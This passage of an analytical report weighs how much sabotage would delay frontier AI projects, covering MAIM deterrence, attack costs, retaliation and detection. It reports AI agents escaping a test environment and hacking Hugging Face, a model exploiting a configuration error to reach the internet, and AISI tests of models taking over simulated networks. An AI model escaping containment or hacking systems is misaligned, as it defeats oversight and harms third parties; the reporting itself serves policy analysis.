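An attack on one developer doesn't destroy what other people know. Employees take their experience with them when they change jobs. Meta's engineers have published papers that explain in detail how to keep 100,000 GPUs working together. When a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, thousands of people may have copies within days.

The gap between competing developers roughly indicates how widely the knowledge has spread. In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, destroying the leading company's work would usually delay the next level of capability by only a few months,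 because another company would then reach it. That matters a great deal to a government that wants to keep a capability from existing at all, but not to one that wants to hold back a particular rival.

Amodei's estimate comes from a participant in the race, and a short gap could have other causes. The companies may have similar numbers of chips, or the followers may learn by studying the leaders' products. A short gap shows that the followers can catch up, but not whether they could do so after losing most of their chips.

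Better methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens, partly because the effects of better methods are hard to separate from those of better data and larger budgets. The rate makes a big difference to how far an attack sets a developer back. The table, calculated for this report, shows how many months a developer that loses half its chips would need to regain its former capacity through better methods and new chips.

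| Time in which better methods halve the computation needed | If new chips double capacity every 12 months | If no new chips arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 6 |
| 12 months | 6 | 12 |
| 24 months | 8 | 24 |
| Methods don't improve | 12 | Never |

When new chips are arriving, a fourfold difference in the rate of improvement changes the delay only from four months to eight. Without new chips, the delay ranges from six months to two years.

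### If chips are the bottleneck

The table assumes that methods improve at the same rate even when a developer loses chips. That may be wrong, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a developer loses half its chips, gets no new ones, and also finds better methods half as fast, a recovery that would have taken six months takes twelve.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that computing capacity mainly determines how capable AI systems are. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and they note that leading companies spend far more on computation than on researchers or data. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because developers' methods and data improved over the same period as their use of computation grew. It does show that no one has reached the top with little computation, and a developer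 without chips would probably fall behind however much its staff knew.

If computation is the bottleneck, the most damaging targets are those that are slow to make. Hendrycks and colleagues say that building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, adding several years. If "several" means four, an ordinary data centre takes one to two years to build (calculated here). A developer with only one site could therefore lose a year or more, while one with more than one site would lose much less, because it could move the run to another site and slow down its other work. Losing specialized power equipment could cause a similar delay even if every chip survived.

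How long a loss of chips sets a developer back also depends on how it pays for new ones. Suppose a developer has 100 units of capacity and expects to double that every year, adding 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. An attack destroys 50. If the planned deliveries still arrive, the developer reaches 200 units three months late and 400 units six weeks late. The delay shrinks because each year's deliveries are larger and make up for the missing 50 units sooner. If the developer can afford new chips only in proportion to those it already has, it stays a full year behind.

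An attack on a chip supplier would stop deliveries. Advanced chips come mainly from a few factories, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe Taiwan as central to their production. Each month without deliveries could set back every customer's growth by about a month, and the attacker may be a customer too. By the earlier condition for damage that spreads to the attacker, a state that cares as much about the gap with its rival as about its own gains should not make such an attack if it would lose half as much as the rival, even if the attack itself took no resources.

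### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Since July 2026, two leading developers have deliberately stopped parts of their training, which offers some evidence about how much lost weeks matter. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using the internet in its research clusters. It later paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run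 waited until 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company again paused training of its most capable models, resuming on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it tightened security, blocked internet access, and had teams of AI agents try to escape (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed.

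OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figure for either. It estimates that its ongoing monitoring of models for dangerous behavior uses about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, though this varies a lot.

Sales figures don't settle the question. OpenAI's sales growth accelerated in the third quarter, which included the August pause and most of the September one. But at the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. There is no evidence that the lost weeks made that model worse, though they might have.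 OpenAI had also held back an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. The company's head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that it "didn't quite meet the bar". A delay of that kind would have happened without any pause in training.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer. Under the ratio form, two contestants keep the same chances of winning if each loses the same share of its output. The pauses at both companies may therefore have hurt each one less than pausing alone would have, whereas a saboteur would try to make only its rival pause.

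OpenAI chose when to pause, kept its checkpoints and chips, and continued its other research and its products. An attack that destroyed a cluster would leave staff with less to do during the interruption. The pauses therefore probably understate how much a lab would lose in the same number of weeks after such an attack.

They also show that a victim's response can delay its work more than the damage does. The September incident destroyed nothing that we know of, yet training stopped for 11 days while OpenAI checked its defences. A developer that found an intruder in its systems might also stop training, perhaps for longer, because it couldn't trust its recent checkpoints until it knew what the intruder had changed. An attack that would delay a careless developer by a few hours could therefore delay a careful one by several weeks.

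In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). No incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the gaps are so small. It would be half of a three-month lead. The finished model might not be six weeks late, though, because researchers can use the time to improve their training methods.

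The most useful evidence would be the planned and actual completion dates of the runs OpenAI held back in August and September. If OpenAI published them, they would show whether a lost week of training delays a model by a week. A run that finished on time would suggest that other work was the bottleneck, while one delayed by much more than the length of the pause would suggest that interruptions keep slowing a project after they end.

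To estimate how much losing chips would delay a project, we would need to know how long developers wait between ordering chips, transformers and generators and putting them to use, and how fast they recovered after fires or long power cuts. It would also help to compare how quickly methods improved at developers whose chip supply fell and at similar developers whose supply did not. If progress slowed roughly in proportion to the chips lost, an attack on chips or their suppliers could set a project back by many months. If progress hardly slowed, the surviving staff could make up much of the loss with better methods.

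## Cheap disruption against expensive training runs

An attack can delay an AI project by a few hours to more than a year. An attacker has to compare that delay with the progress it could have bought for itself with the same money, and consider how the victim might respond. The best-known argument that governments will choose to attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang.

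Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state with sole control of artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly every mental task, could dominate all the others. Each state would therefore threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed to be getting close, by covertly degrading a training run or physically damaging the equipment. If the threat worked, nobody would have to carry it out. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

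Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give several reasons why such sabotage would be fairly easy. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is lax. Powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on staying ahead.

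The threat of sabotage alone could slow a rival. If a developer that spends 50 billion dollars a year moved 5% of it into protection, it would give up 2.5 billion dollars of productive effort, or about 18 days' worth (calculated here), even if nobody attacked. Some of that spending would make sense anyway because it also keeps thieves from copying the model.

### What an operation costs

No government has published the price of an attack on a frontier developer. The best public evidence that hacking is getting cheaper comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models. In one series of tests, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are fragments of text, and developers charge by the token. AISI estimates that, within this limit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes.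 AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over time, and says this understates what the best models can do.

A longer AISI test simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Bowley reports in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* that the best attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80, took around ten hours and completed 22 steps. Those steps would take a person about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole takeover. Claude Mythos Preview is a later Anthropic model that costs five times as much per token. The first version AISI tested completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

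If each Mythos attempt used as many tokens as the Opus one, it would cost about $400, and each success about $1,300 (calculated here). Fourteen hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour would cost $2,100, so on this test the model is cheaper, but not dramatically so. The bigger change is that an attacker with enough money could run a thousand attempts at once, whereas few governments could find a thousand experts.

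These prices are for breaking into an easy target. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it network access. The simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A developer that has spent heavily on security would be a harder target than any in these tests.

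Finding unknown flaws in software is also getting cheaper. Wired-GOV's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* puts the market price of a program that exploits an unknown browser flaw at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. Mythos Preview reportedly helped identify 271 flaws in Firefox alone, though their severity is unknown and turning a flaw into a working attack takes further work.

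Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Willison (2026) cites Drew Breunig's conclusion that a system's owner now has to spend more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A developer with a $50 billion budget could spend ten times as much as a $50 million operation by using 1% of its money. But developers may not choose to do so if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about their priorities.

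The closest thing to a field test is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. No state ordered the attack, and there is no public figure for what it would have cost as a deliberate operation. The intrusion shows that AI agents can get into a real AI company's systems, which the simulations could not establish. The best-documented delay was OpenAI's own two-week pause, which suggests that an attacker who loses control of its tools may lose more time than its victim.

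Data centres have also been attacked physically. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a strike nearby. Amazon reported structural damage and loss of power, and advised customers to move their work elsewhere. These sites sold general cloud computing, so the strikes are weak evidence of how long an attack would halt a frontier training run. Iran was also already at war, so it had much less to fear from retaliation than a government attacking in peacetime.

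### Fifty million dollars against five days

Suppose two rivals each spend 50 billion dollars a year on frontier AI, about as much as OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026. A day of progress then costs each of them about 137 million dollars. One rival spends 50 million dollars on an operation that delays the other by five days, or about 1.4% of a year. By the one-per-cent rule, this improves the attacker's chances about as much as raising its own output by 1.4%, which would cost 685 million dollars, nearly 14 times as much as the sabotage.

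The attack may fail, however, and the victim may retaliate. In millions of dollars, the attacker's expected gain over spending the money on effort is

137 × (chance of success × delay − expected days lost to retaliation) − 50

| Delay if the attack succeeds | Chance of success | Expected days lost to retaliation | Net gain (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 100% | 0 | 635 |
| 5 days | 50% | 0 | 292 |
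| 5 days | 10% | 0 | 18 |
| 5 days | 50% | 2.5 | −50 |
| 5 days | 100% | 5 | −50 |
| 2.5 hours | 100% | 0 | −36 |
| 22 days | 10% | 0 | 251 |
| 22 days | 10% | 5 | −434 |

The price of the operation matters little. At 50 million, the attack is profitable if the expected delay exceeds about nine hours, and cutting the price to 5 million would add only 45 million to any row. Retaliation matters much more. If it delays the attacker by five days, the gain disappears and the attacker has wasted its 50 million, while any third developer has gained five days on both.

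A simple interruption delays a developer with hourly checkpoints by 2.5 hours, while a fault that goes unnoticed for 20 days delays it by 22 days. An attacker therefore gains little by merely stopping a run. It needs either to do lasting damage or to frighten the developer into stopping for longer than the damage requires, as OpenAI did in September.

The delay is worth 685 million only if the attack holds up everything the rival does. If the stopped run uses a fifth of the rival's capacity and the rest carries on, the delay is worth 137 million. That still exceeds the cost of the operation, but a one-in-three chance of success would no longer justify it.

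The attacker's size also matters if the contest depends on the ratio of the two outputs. An attacker that spends 5 billion a year can raise its own output by 1.4% for about 68 million, so the operation is barely better than productive effort. If the contest depends on the absolute gap in output instead, the loss of five days of the larger rival's work is worth 685 million to an attacker of any size.

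### Whether the threat would stop anyone

The comparison so far treats sabotage as a way to gain on a rival. MAIM is meant to stop a race, but a threat can be worth carrying out even if it is too weak to stop one.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the choice between two states as advocates of racing see it. The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent people at every mental task. If neither state races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture and warn that only the order of the numbers is meaningful, but the payoffs are still convenient for testing a threat.

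As an extension worked out here, suppose the state that held back can attack a lone racer at a cost of 0.5, and a successful attack returns both states' payoffs to 2, before that cost. If the attack succeeds with probability q, the racer expects 4 − 2q, so racing is worse than the 3 it would get by holding back only if q is above 50%. The attacker expects 2q − 0.5, which is more than the 0 it gets by not attacking if q is above 25%.

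At a success rate of one in three, the attack is worth making but doesn't deter the racer, so both the race and the sabotage happen. The threat of attack also can't end a race that both states have joined, because a state that stops racing to attack gets at most 1.5, compared with 2 for continuing to race. Cheap but unreliable sabotage could therefore be the worst case for stability.

Critics doubt that the success rate would be high. Summarizing an earlier RAND critique in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.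 Mazarr's objection applies more to missile strikes than to a cyber operation, which doesn't have to reach every site if they all depend on the same software. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who only wants a five-day delay.

The RAND critics also ask why the threat of sabotage would persuade a state to stop its project, since stopping would cause it to lose about as much as sabotage could. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat helps even if the state refuses to stop, because it makes the state pay for protection and makes especially provocative methods riskier than others. Their reply better supports the claim that the threat could slow a race than the claim that it could prevent one.

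In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25% for all three steps. The same numbers imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (calculated here). These are one analyst's judgements, and there is no record of similar cases to check them against.

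### Retaliation that costs more than time

A victim of sabotage may retaliate with something much worse than a matching delay. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Even a tiny chance of war can outweigh the gain. If a war would cost the attacker 1 trillion dollars, a chance of about one in 1,600 would cancel the 635 million dollars it would gain at best from the operation (calculated here). The loss from a war between nuclear powers could be many times larger. A government would need to be extremely sure of how its rival would respond, and it couldn't learn this by trial and error.

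Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who attacked. The saboteur acts before the rival finishes, and the rival loses its project whether or not it can identify the attacker. This is a fair reply to critics who fault MAIM for not matching the nuclear model, but it doesn't address retaliation against the saboteur, which changes the calculations above.

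They also argue that vague threats can deter. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested this by taking down the American power grid. But that is a threat of retaliation. If it protects the grid, a similar threat could protect data centres and so discourage the sabotage on which MAIM relies.

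Their broader reply is that the danger comes from the race, because a state that fears a rival's superintelligence may attack with or without a doctrine. They say agreed warnings and gradual steps would make a mistake less likely. Mazarr thinks a doctrine would make things worse, because each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what the earlier RAND essay called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Both sides are predicting how frightened governments would behave, and neither offers much evidence.

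### Knowing when to attack

A state that wants to stop a bid for dominance has to recognize it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that any such plan assumes there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect, and that stopping a project at that level would prevent what they fear.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why deterrence through the threat of sabotage could fail. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A state that stockpiles chips may only be building a national cloud service. Each side also has reason to hide its progress, and a side that expects an attack may decide to strike first.

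Suppose one in ten large AI build-ups is a real bid for dominance, and spies recognize 80% of the real bids but also raise the alarm over 20% of the harmless projects. Out of 100 build-ups, they would flag 8 real bids and 18 harmless projects. If every flagged project were attacked, about seven in ten attacks would hit the wrong target. Even if the spies missed no real bids and raised false alarms over only 10% of harmless projects, nearly half the attacks would still be mistakes.

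Hendrycks and Khoja propose a clearer signal, an "intelligence recursion," in which a large number of AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. They say that in most projections, months to years would pass between the start of this process and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also expect that inspections could eventually supplement spying, but AI Frontiers doubts that the inspection tools would be ready soon enough.

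The uncertainty that undermines MAIM as a way to keep the peace does little to discourage a government that only wants to hold back a competitor, because sabotage prompted by a false alarm still delays the rival by five days.

### The prize and the size of the lead

Sabotage is most worthwhile when one contestant takes the whole of a fixed prize. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence would be such a prize, because a state that had it alone could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. Delaney doubts that it could neutralize them, since states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attacker would have to disable every warhead to be safe.

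Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and reach some fields long before others. New discoveries need testing and new products need factories, so a lead in AI would take years to turn into power. On this view, no single moment decides the contest, and much of the value reaches other countries through trade and research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner could dominate the losers.

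Governments' beliefs about the AI competition will matter sooner than whether those beliefs are right. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. If so, the fear behind MAIM is weaker in practice than in theory, although one dramatic advance could quickly change that.

The size of the lead is just as uncertain. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025, a gap that is hard to turn into dominance at the present pace. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion would greatly speed up research. If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would become five years of ordinary progress, and each day of delay would lose ten days of ordinary progress. The five-day operation would then have the same effect as nearly 7 billion dollars of effort.

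That calculation applies to two rivals who are nearly level. If only the first to finish wins, a state six months behind gains almost nothing from a five-day delay. It would have to delay the leader by about 180 days, which would take 36 operations of the size assumed here and cost 1.8 billion in total if every one succeeded. That looks affordable, but the leader would learn from the first few attacks, so later ones would cost more or fail. A decisive prize therefore favours sabotage on a scale that the victim could hardly ignore.

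### Who would attack

The leader has less reason to risk a conflict, because it expects to win anyway. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

A follower that copies the leader has a reason not to sabotage it, because the follower shares in the leader's progress. Suppose the leader has 100 units of output, and the follower has 20 of its own plus copies of 60% of the leader's. Under the simple ratio rule, the follower's chance of winning is 80/180, or 44.4%. If it destroys 10 of the leader's units, it also has 6 fewer to copy, and its chance rises to only 45.1%. If it kept those 6 units, its chance would be 47.1% (calculated here). In this example, copying removes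 about three-quarters of the gain from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and theft closes the gap without destroying anything.

Having many rivals also makes sabotage less worthwhile, at least between companies. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models. A company that attacks one of them also helps the others, which contribute nothing, and it risks prosecution under laws that don't bind a foreign government in the same way.

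A state that stops a rival country's leading company sets that country back only until its second company catches up. To do more, the attacker has to hit several companies at once or something they all depend on, such as their chip supply. But with only two states seriously competing, few bystanders gain from a successful attack.

### Secrecy and protection

A saboteur who stays hidden avoids most retaliation, and so has good reason to use a quiet cyber operation instead of a missile. But MAIM also requires warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to start with mild sabotage and escalate gradually, so that the rival understands what provoked them. A rival that mistakes an attack for a hardware fault gets no warning, so the saboteur has to make the attack recognizable and risk retaliation.

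Developers can make sabotage less worthwhile by protecting their projects, but analysts disagree about whether they should. Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening the AI industry, along with promises not to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because others most fear a project that nobody can stop. Barnett and Scher point out that this leaves a narrow range for security, which has to be strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough that governments can still watch and sabotage one another. They rate the risk of war under these conditions as high.

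Protection can be a good investment for a developer. Suppose it reduces the expected delay in the example from five days to six hours. The attacker would then pay 50 million dollars for a delay worth 34 million, so it would do better to spend the money on its own training. A developer that expected four such attacks a year would save about 2.6 billion dollars' worth of progress, so it could justify spending up to that much on protection (calculated here). The four attacks would have cost the attacker 200 million, so even a successful defence can cost the developer far more than the attacker would have spent.
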